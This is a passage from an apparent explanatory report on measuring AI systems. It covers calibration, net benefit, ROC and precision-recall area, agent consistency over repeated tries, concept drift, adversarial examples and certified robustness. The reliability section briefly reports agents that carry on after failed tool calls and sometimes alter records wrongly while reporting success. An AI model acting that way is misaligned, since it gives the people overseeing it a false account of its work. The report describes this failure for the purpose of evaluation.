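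Van Calster and colleagues showed this problem in practice with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. They applied it to 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. The model's probabilities were too low on average, as 23 per cent more women had cancer than it predicted. When they adjusted the probabilities to fit the data better, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation got markedly worse.

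The threshold result helps explain why F1 fell. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10 per cent, the original model had an F1 of 82 per cent. Its maximum F1 was therefore at least 82 per cent, so maximising F1 would require a threshold of roughly 41 per cent or more. Raising the probabilities put more women above the 10 per cent threshold, whereas maximising F1 would have meant flagging fewer. A researcher who relied on F1 would have rejected the better model.

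### Calibration and net benefit

If doctors act on a model's stated probabilities, those probabilities must be accurate as well as rank patients correctly. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ROC area unchanged at 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery. A calibration plot reveals this error by showing the stated probabilities against the share of patients given each probability who turned out to have cancer. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot to a single summary number because a model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones.

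Net benefit measures whether acting on a model's alarms does more good than harm. For *N* cases and a decision threshold *t*, it is

TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true positive, so each false alarm subtracts a ninth of a true positive. At that threshold Finley's net benefit is (28 − 72/9)/2,803, or about 7 per 1,000 forecasts, compared with zero for never warning and −91 per 1,000 for always warning.

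Rearranging the formula shows that net benefit is positive only when precision is higher than the decision threshold. Finley's precision was 28 per cent, so his warnings had a positive net benefit for anyone who would take shelter at a lower risk than that. A threshold of 28 per cent corresponds to a miss being about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. To be worth using, a model also has to do better than treating everyone, which for Finley means a threshold above 0.85 per cent, the share of his "no tornado" forecasts that a tornado followed.

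At the 10 per cent threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, and its net benefit was 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would score 0.43, which looks like a trivial difference. But compared with operating on everyone, the model spares 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery and misses 20 cancers. At nine to one, sparing 296 women is worth about 33 cancers found, so the model comes out ahead by 13. With a threshold of 5 per cent, sparing the same 296 women would be worth only about 16, and those 20 misses would be too many. (The real model would flag more women at 5 per cent, and Van Calster and colleagues found that it still did better than operating on everyone.)

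Doctors disagree about where to set the threshold. Clinicians from different countries gave values from 5 to 40 per cent for ADNEX. A decision curve plots net benefit over the whole reasonable range of thresholds. If one model is best throughout, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice of model. The principle goes back to Nichols, who wrote in 1890, according to Murphy, that the wisdom of a warning depends on "not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance".

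### ROC area or precision-recall area?

Many researchers believe that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than ROC area when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

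McDermott and colleagues prove that ROC area and precision-recall area differ in how they weigh mistakes, where a mistake is a positive case ranked just below a negative one. Correcting any such mistake raises ROC area by the same amount, but it raises precision-recall area more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking.

Suppose a reader ranks 100 scans from most to least suspicious, and the only two with tumours rank 2nd and 10th. The precision-recall column below uses average precision, a common approximation to the area under the curve.

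| Ranking | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours 2nd and 10th | 95.4% | 35% |
| Tumours 1st and 10th | 95.9% | 60% |
| Tumours 2nd and 9th | 95.9% | 36% |

Suppose radiologists have time to check only the nine top-ranked scans. Moving one tumour from 2nd place to 1st doesn't change which scans they check, but moving another from 10th to 9th could save a patient. A team that selected its model by the area under the precision-recall curve would pick the first improvement, which is the wrong one here. It would be the right one if the laboratory could afford only one test. In both cases 2 per cent of the scans are positive, so the rarity of tumours doesn't determine which improvement is better.

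Choosing models by precision-recall area can also be unfair to groups in which a condition is rare. When the condition is much more common in one group than another, the highest scores mostly belong to the first group, and improvements among the highest scores raise precision-recall area most. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5 and 1 per cent. Repeatedly choosing changes that raised precision-recall area helped the group with the higher base rate and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, worsened the ranking for the other group. Choosing by ROC area improved both. On four real datasets, the effect was mild and the results were mixed where base rates were similar, but the bias grew with the difference in base rates.

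They recommend ROC area for comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used, and for screening, where misses are harmful. Precision-recall area suits cases where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

Christen and colleagues say that ROC area should never be used to compare classifiers, because it in effect averages performance over a range of thresholds that differs from one classifier to the next. They suspect that precision-recall area may have the same flaw, and suggest the H-measure, which averages over a stated distribution instead. Van Calster and colleagues include ROC area in their recommended set, but only as a measure of ranking, and add that no value of it is high enough to make a model "useful". The disagreement matters most when two models' ROC curves cross, because the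 better model then depends on the threshold. Comparing their net benefit at the relevant thresholds can show which one to prefer.

### The case for F1

F1 began in document search. Its formula omits true negatives, which is an advantage there because no one can count the irrelevant pages that a search engine correctly left out.

The same reasoning applies to record linkage, finding entries in two databases that refer to the same person. Hand and Christen use two versions of a North Carolina voter register with about 224,000 records each, which makes 50 billion possible pairs. To save time, the software compares only the 3.5 million pairs that share some feature, such as similar-sounding names. Suppose a method wrongly links 10,000 pairs. Its false positive rate is 0.3 per cent if only the compared pairs are counted, but 0.00002 per cent if all possible non-matching pairs are counted. Precision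 is the same either way, and so is F1 if the shortcut loses no true matches.

Measures that include true negatives add little in these cases. Doolittle noticed in 1888 that, as the total number of cases grows without limit, his measure approaches precision multiplied by recall. The Matthews correlation is the square root of his measure, so it approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall. For Finley, with 2,680 true negatives, the two are already close: the geometric mean is 0.39 and the correlation is 0.38.

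Critics of F1 mostly concede that it can be defensible for some tasks. Powers insists that a better measure always exists, but calls F1 "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class. Van Calster and colleagues limit their criticism to medical decisions and exclude tasks such as marking lesions on an image, where "true negative" has no clear meaning. This defence doesn't extend to a system that reads scans and labels whole patients, because healthy patients can be counted and a false alarm can harm them.

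### Too few positive cases

Even the right measure can mislead when it is calculated from few cases. Finley's recall of 55 per cent is based on only 51 tornadoes, so its 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from about 41 to 68 per cent. The interval for his precision of 28 per cent runs from 20 to 37 per cent. His accuracy looks far more certain, at 96 to 97 per cent, but only because it includes thousands of easy forecasts of quiet weather.

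These intervals assume that each tornado is independent of the others. Since one storm system can produce several, the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many positive cases. Finley would have needed roughly 200 tornadoes, which at his base rate means about 11,000 forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class. With 100 cases, a recall near 50 per cent is still uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, finding 100 patients would take a random sample of 100,000 people. Adding known patients to the test set is cheaper, but the team must then recalculate precision for the true base rate.

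### Choosing a measure

Wladimir Köppen, who wrote about weather forecasts in 1893, thought that finding one irreproachable number for a forecast's worth was "almost as impossible as to estimate the value of a person". Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, start from the problem instead and match the measure to it. In practice, the choice depends mainly on what people will do with the output:

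- If a model gives probabilities that guide decisions about individuals, use the set that Van Calster and colleagues recommend: ROC area, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities for positive and negative cases.
- If a system gives only yes-or-no answers, publish all four counts, and compare its total cost with the cost of never and always raising an alarm.
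- If people will act on only the top few results, report precision for the number they can handle, such as the first 20 molecules.
- If true negatives are uncountable, as in search or record linkage, report precision and recall. F1 can then serve as a summary, preferably with every system returning the same number of results.
- If groups differ in their base rates, report results for each group, and don't select models by precision-recall area.

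A team should report the number of positive cases, the base rate and a confidence interval for recall, whichever measure it uses. It should also say how it looked for missed cases. In the Swedish breast screening trial published in 2026, researchers did this by counting interval cancers.

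## What does reliability add to accuracy?

Accuracy, precision and recall are usually measured by running a system once on each test case. A company that wants an AI system to handle refunds without supervision also needs to know whether the system will handle the same request the same way tomorrow, and how long it will run before it fails. Leslie's definition of reliability combines consistency with adherence to a specification, but it doesn't include a measure of either.

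Engineers define reliability much as NIST does, but as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. In the simplest case, failures come at a constant rate λ, and the reliability over a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Suppose the server that runs a hospital's scan reader crashes once per 1,000 hours on average. Its chance of running without a crash is 97.6 per cent for a day but only 49 per cent for a 30-day month, so a reliability figure is meaningless without a period of time.

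Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The definition requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, a list of the demands the system will face, and limits on its operating conditions. An agent might issue the right refund after skipping the identity check, and people may disagree about whether that is a failure. It might also encounter any request or web page, while the software around it keeps changing. The definition is easier to apply to a model that reads medical scans, because the hospital knows roughly what scans will arrive and what counts as a wrong answer.

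### Two ways to score 90 per cent

Two hypothetical agents each succeed 90 per cent of the time. Agent A always completes nine of ten tasks and always fails the other, while agent B completes each task in nine out of ten attempts. If B's attempts are independent, its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

| | Average success | All eight tries succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
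|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | 43% | Over 99.9% |

Agent A is usually easier to manage, because its owner can find the task it fails and give that task to a person, whereas B can fail on any task. But repetition can correct B's mistakes. If B answers a question three times and the majority answer is used, it is right 97 per cent of the time, while A doesn't improve. Repetition helps with tasks like reading a scan, but not after an agent has already acted on a mistake, such as by refunding the wrong customer.

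### Repeated tries

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k, a score for the middle column of the table. It is the chance that all *k* tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Testers run each task several times and count the successes. They estimate pass^k for that task by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes by the number of ways to choose *k* of the runs. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Squaring the observed 80 per cent gives 64 per cent, which is too high on average. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the answer that works.

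According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single try but only 25 per cent on all eight tries. If it had had the same 61 per cent chance of completing every task on each try, it would have completed only 2 per cent on all eight. So GPT-4o was partly like Agent A, completing some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

The same test separates more recent models that look equal on average. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 tries at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The researchers checked the database afterwards and counted a try as a failure if any change was wrong, missing or unwanted.

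| Model | One try | All 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have success rates within the margin of error of each other on a single try, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at nearly half the tasks, compared with fewer than a fifth for Kimi-K3. A buyer who looked only at average success rates would see no reason to prefer either model.

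Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can vary from one try to the next. Real customers vary too, so this is a fair test of a customer-service agent, but it doesn't isolate the agent's own consistency.

Across the models, about 80 per cent of failures occurred because the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10 per cent of failures, it changed the records wrongly, in some cases while reporting success. A company that monitors only what the agent tells customers would miss many of these failures.

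### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues go beyond repeated success and divide reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, meaning that repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same;
- robustness to faults and reworded requests;
- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded;
- safety, which they limit to how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm results.

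This reverses Leslie's arrangement, in which robustness includes reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general research problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, which originally had 50 airline tasks before other researchers found errors in 24 of them. Each model attempted each task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Results still varied, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change an answer.

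For each task, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, so the consistency score is useful only alongside accuracy.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, while outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same task.

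The overall score depends on how Rabanser and colleagues chose to weight its parts, and the 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The researchers reasonably leave safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The newest models they tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra, whose results on the office tasks suggest that consistency may since have improved, at least for some models.

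Researchers disagree about what varies between runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents use the same tools in the same order and change only the details of each request. Across its 19 tasks and six models, these changes had no clear effect on success. The tasks probably explain the difference between the findings, since open-ended web research allows many more orders than a short series of tool calls. The difference matters to auditors because a fixed sequence of steps is much easier to check.

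### Does higher accuracy solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they think current models are too far from perfect for gains in accuracy alone to make them reliable.

Even on easy questions, a small error rate matters more when a model has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

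Part of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The scores don't show how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model in a trial group had already got wrong. All five models got at least one answer right in every family, which shows that they could nearly always find the right answer.

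Small error rates compound over long tasks in the same way. If a single mistake makes the task fail, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that performance declines more steeply than a constant error rate would produce, since average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long tasks to 44 per cent in the last third. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same experiment found that agents rarely recover after a first error, and an agent that stays wrong lowers the later average even if its chance of making that first error never changes.

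Consistency isn't always desirable, either. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well and be of little use.

### How much evidence does a low failure rate need?

Suppose a system has handled *n* independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

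| Cases in a row without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(With only ten cases the shortcut gives 30 per cent, which is a little too high.)

Agents are often tested with only a small number of runs. In *Business Arena* (2026), models ran a simulated business ten times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average result but finished one run with less than its starting capital, which four other models never did. This may reflect a difference in reliability, but one loss against none is weak evidence, because a model with no losses in ten runs could still lose money up to a quarter of the time.

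A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A team that planned 3,000 tests to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, and then saw one failure, would need about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim.

The cases also have to be independent and similar to those the system will handle in use. Running the same 100 questions ten times gives 1,000 answers, but they cover only 100 questions, and more runs can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives formulas that separate the uncertainty due to having few tries per task from the uncertainty due to having few tasks.

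### Miles without a death

The best-known application of this calculation is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

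That is the minimum. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven about as far as the RAND minimum. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is strong evidence about injuries, because people would have suffered about 208 reported injuries over that distance at the 2013 national rate, and chance can't explain a reduction of that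 size.

The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, one would expect about three deaths, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have one or none about 21 per cent of the time. Nor can one assume that deaths fall in proportion to injuries, because fatal crashes may differ from those that only injure people, for instance in speed. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, since it includes motorcycles and country roads.

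Engineers define reliability "under stated conditions," so a system's record in one setting may not predict its performance in another. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. Millions of safe miles on city streets give little information about how a car will behave on a freeway. A major software update raises a similar problem, because the miles recorded before it were driven by a different system.

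*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises the RAND calculation for starting from complete ignorance. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and the miles driven should add to the confidence those precautions justify. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a car's death rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles and a 10 per cent chance that it is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance of the worse rate falls to about 1 per cent. This approach requires far fewer miles than the RAND calculation, but only if the engineers had good grounds for the original 90 per cent. The post still describes the simpler RAND calculation as useful, because people keep claiming very high levels of safety on far too little evidence.

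### Concept drift

All of this evidence describes the past. When concept drift sets in, the model stays the same but its answers get worse.

From 2008, Google Flu Trends used the number of flu-related searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. The official count took a week or two longer, so a good estimate would have given hospitals an early warning. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that Google's estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and at one point in the 2012–13 season it was more than double the official figure. Official data from three weeks earlier gave a more accurate estimate for the current week.

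One likely cause was that Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, so people who weren't ill may have made more of the searches that the model used as signs of flu. Drift was probably not the only problem, because an earlier version of the model had already missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

The most direct way to detect drift is to keep comparing a model's answers with the truth. Google could have done this, because the official figures arrived every week. If errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, eight high estimates in a row would occur by chance only 0.4 per cent of the time. (Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be alike, so the real figure is higher, but 100 weeks out of 108 leaves no room for doubt.)

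A team usually has to check a sample of a system's decisions to detect a change in its error rate. Say a spam filter has an error rate of 3 per cent, and each week someone checks 500 of its decisions by hand. About 15 will be wrong. If the team investigates whenever it finds 27 or more errors, it will have a false alarm only once in several years. If the error rate doubles to 6 per cent, the team has about a three in four chance of noticing in the first week. A rise to 4 per cent would take about three months to detect on average. A larger sample would shorten the delay.

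A hospital may not learn that a scan reader missed a tumour until the tumour causes symptoms, a year or more later. In the meantime, the hospital can monitor the reader's inputs. If the average brightness of the images jumps on the day a new scanner arrives, someone should check the reader's accuracy at once. But input monitoring can't catch every kind of drift. When spammers start to copy the wording of real invoices, the spam filter's incoming mail looks more ordinary, even though the filter makes more mistakes.

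Companies that rent a language model over the internet also face the risk that the supplier will change the model without telling them. *GardenBench* (2026) is a set of tests that costs less than $50 a run, which is cheap enough for users to check daily whether the same questions still get the same answers. Such tests can detect changes in the model but not in the world. Google Flu Trends would have passed one every day, since the same searches would always have produced the same estimate.

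## How is robustness defined and measured?

An AI system that reads medical scans can give correct answers consistently for a year and then fail on the first slightly blurred image. Testers therefore measure robustness by changing the inputs. They can't try every change, so a robustness figure always refers to a particular set of changes, such as blur up to a certain strength or scans from one other hospital.

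### Ordinary error and robust error

Machine learning researchers score each answer with a loss, a number that is higher the worse the answer is. Ordinary error is the average loss on *n* test cases:

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*),

where *f* is the model, *x* an input and *y* its correct answer. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, replace each loss with the worst one that an allowed change δ can cause. On test data, their robust error is

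(1/*n*) Σ max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*),

where the maximum runs over every δ in the allowed set. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer 0, ordinary error is simply the error rate. Robust error is then the share of cases in which at least one allowed change, including no change at all, leads to a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

Suppose two readers, C and D, take a test made up of ten scans and a darker, a blurred and a tilted copy of each. Both readers get nine of the ten originals right and fail every version of the tenth. For the other nine scans, Reader C reads all three copies correctly for six scans and none correctly for the other three. Reader D reads exactly two of the three copies correctly for each of the nine.

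| | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered copies | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader C | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Reader D | 90% | 60% | 0% |

If the changes happen by chance, the two readers are equally good, but someone who can choose the change will defeat Reader D every time. Reader D is an extreme case of what Leslie calls brittleness, since it is accurate on familiar inputs but fails on slightly different ones.

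### Blur, noise and typing errors

Natural corruptions are unintended changes, such as blur from an out-of-focus lens. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested image classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They applied 15 corruptions, including fog, motion blur and heavy compression, each at five strengths. None of the classifiers had trained on the altered photographs.

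AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassified 43.5 per cent of the clean photographs, and ResNet-50, from 2015, misclassified 23.9 per cent, which is 45 per cent fewer errors. On the corrupted photographs, ResNet-50 made only 23 per cent fewer errors, though it still did better under every corruption. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much accuracy each network lost to corruption, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

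"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" scores an image classifier by averaging its errors across types of corruption. An average is suitable for measuring robustness to accidental corruption, but it can hide a weakness to one type. ResNet-50 made 57 per cent as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changed, but 89 per cent as many when the photographs looked as if they had been taken through frosted glass.

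Typing errors in a prompt are the closest equivalent, for a language model, to blur in a photograph. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changes in spacing reduce the accuracy of even the largest models by several points, and that commercial frontier models are similarly susceptible.

Rewording a prompt can affect a model's score more than misspelling it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, scores with the best and worst wordings differed by 45 points. In a study of 20 models and 39 tasks, rewording the instructions changed which models ranked higher.

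Other studies found less change when they reworded the questions themselves. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that individual answers change even when overall accuracy and rough rankings stay the same, which matters to someone who asks a question only once.

The order of the options also affects results. *Safety-Flag* (2026) describes a test in which small models acted as content moderators, choosing between lettered answers for "flag" and "do not flag". Swapping the letters raised Gemma-2-9B's miss rate on one benchmark from 6 to 46 per cent and lowered its false alarm rate from 26 to 4 per cent. Rewording the policy barely changed either rate. Gemma-2-9B is small and old by late 2026 standards, but small changes to a question can affect the leading models too, as their lower scores on Kelly and colleagues' families of near-identical questions showed.

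### A new hospital

A model may also have to work in a place or for a population that its training data didn't include. The usual test is external validation, which means running the model on data from somewhere that supplied none of its training data.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested a neural network on X-rays from an institution it wasn't trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions, and trained the network to detect pneumonia using those from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its area under the ROC curve was 0.931 out of a possible 1 on new X-rays from those two institutions, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

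Much of the difference probably came from a shortcut. About a third of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of NIH's, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Another network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an ROC area of 0.861.

The shortcut doesn't help within a single hospital, and the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals that supplied its training data, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few for a precise comparison. The score of 0.931 had overstated the network's skill. Networks trained at just one hospital did sometimes get worse elsewhere. For example, the Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717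 at NIH.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The models were accurate on data from sources used in training but performed poorly on data from new sources, and they could rely on differences between X-ray machines. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high accuracy under fixed conditions often depends on shortcuts that fail when the conditions change. These shortcuts can also fail at the original hospital if its patients or equipment change over time, which is a form of concept drift.

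### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give the wrong label. One of their networks read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.6 per cent. Changing each pixel, typically by 6 per cent of the brightness range, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise nearly twice as strong caused no errors, and noise five times as strong caused errors on 5 per cent of the images.

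Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs. For example, a score might be the sum of 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.14, because most of the changes cancel out. Choosing each pixel's direction so that every change pushes the score the wrong way moves it by 3.9, 28 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it is larger for larger images.

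The problem remains unsolved, and Higham writes that all AI classifiers seem to be susceptible. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A limit of 8/255 means that each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, can move by at most 8 steps, or about 3 per cent. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these figures for the most robust model on each of three collections:

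| Collection | Limit per pixel | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist, but there may be little room for improvement on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues predicted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90 per cent as models and datasets grew. They estimated that people would also score about 90 per cent, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer look like what they are labelled as. Reaching that level by scale alone would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

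### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to train a model on adversarial examples. A typical version works like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and make a small random change to each.
2. For every pixel, work out whether making it lighter or darker would increase the loss, and move it one small step in that direction.
3. Trim any change that exceeds the limit, then repeat the previous step, usually ten times in all.
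4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and move on to the next batch.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step search means each round of training takes about nine times as much computation. Tsipras and colleagues compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, using a limit of 8/255. The ordinary model had an accuracy of 92.2 per cent and a robust accuracy of zero. With adversarial training, the figures were 79.6 and 41.9 per cent.

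*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness. A ten-step search may not find the worst change to an image, so the model learns to resist only the changes that the search found. Measuring robust accuracy has the same weakness, because a model that classifies an image correctly under four attacks may misclassify it under a fifth. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that worked against known attacks and then failed against better ones.

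### Certified guarantees

A certificate is a proof that changing a particular input by less than a stated amount can't alter a model's answer. Formal verification is one way to get such a proof. The tester writes the network and the allowed changes as mathematical constraints, and a solver either proves that the answer can't change or finds a change that alters it. The computation required grows with the number of neurons, which rules out real-time use on large networks. Faster verifiers use approximations and sometimes return "unknown".

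Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. The more decisive the vote, the larger the change to the input that the certificate covers. But the method requires many runs for each input, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent.

Brau and colleagues focus on networks with a built-in limit on how far the output can move when the input changes. The limit is the Lipschitz constant, *L*. If *L* is 1, the scores can't move further than the input does. Say that such a network scores a scan 2.9 for "clear" and 2.2 for "possible tumour", a margin of 0.7. The certified size is

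margin/(*L*√2) = 0.7/1.41 = 0.49.

The √2 is there because a single change can both lower the winning score and raise the other. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On an image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.49 could alter one pixel by nearly half the brightness range, or every pixel by less than 2 per cent of it.

Computing this certificate takes only one run of the network, but designers have to build and train the network to allow it. The method doesn't yet work well for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because their central mechanism, attention, has no Lipschitz limit. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

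A certificate shows only that a model's answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Testers therefore count only the answers that are both correct and certified, which gives a minimum for robust accuracy. Testing the model with attacks gives a maximum. If a model gives correct, certified answers for 60 per cent of scans and stays correct under attack on 75 per cent, its true robust accuracy is between 60 and 75 per cent.

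### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited training data. They prove it for an invented task in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is always +1 or −1 and points to the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, but shifted by 0.03 towards the right answer. Averaging them reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average points to the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

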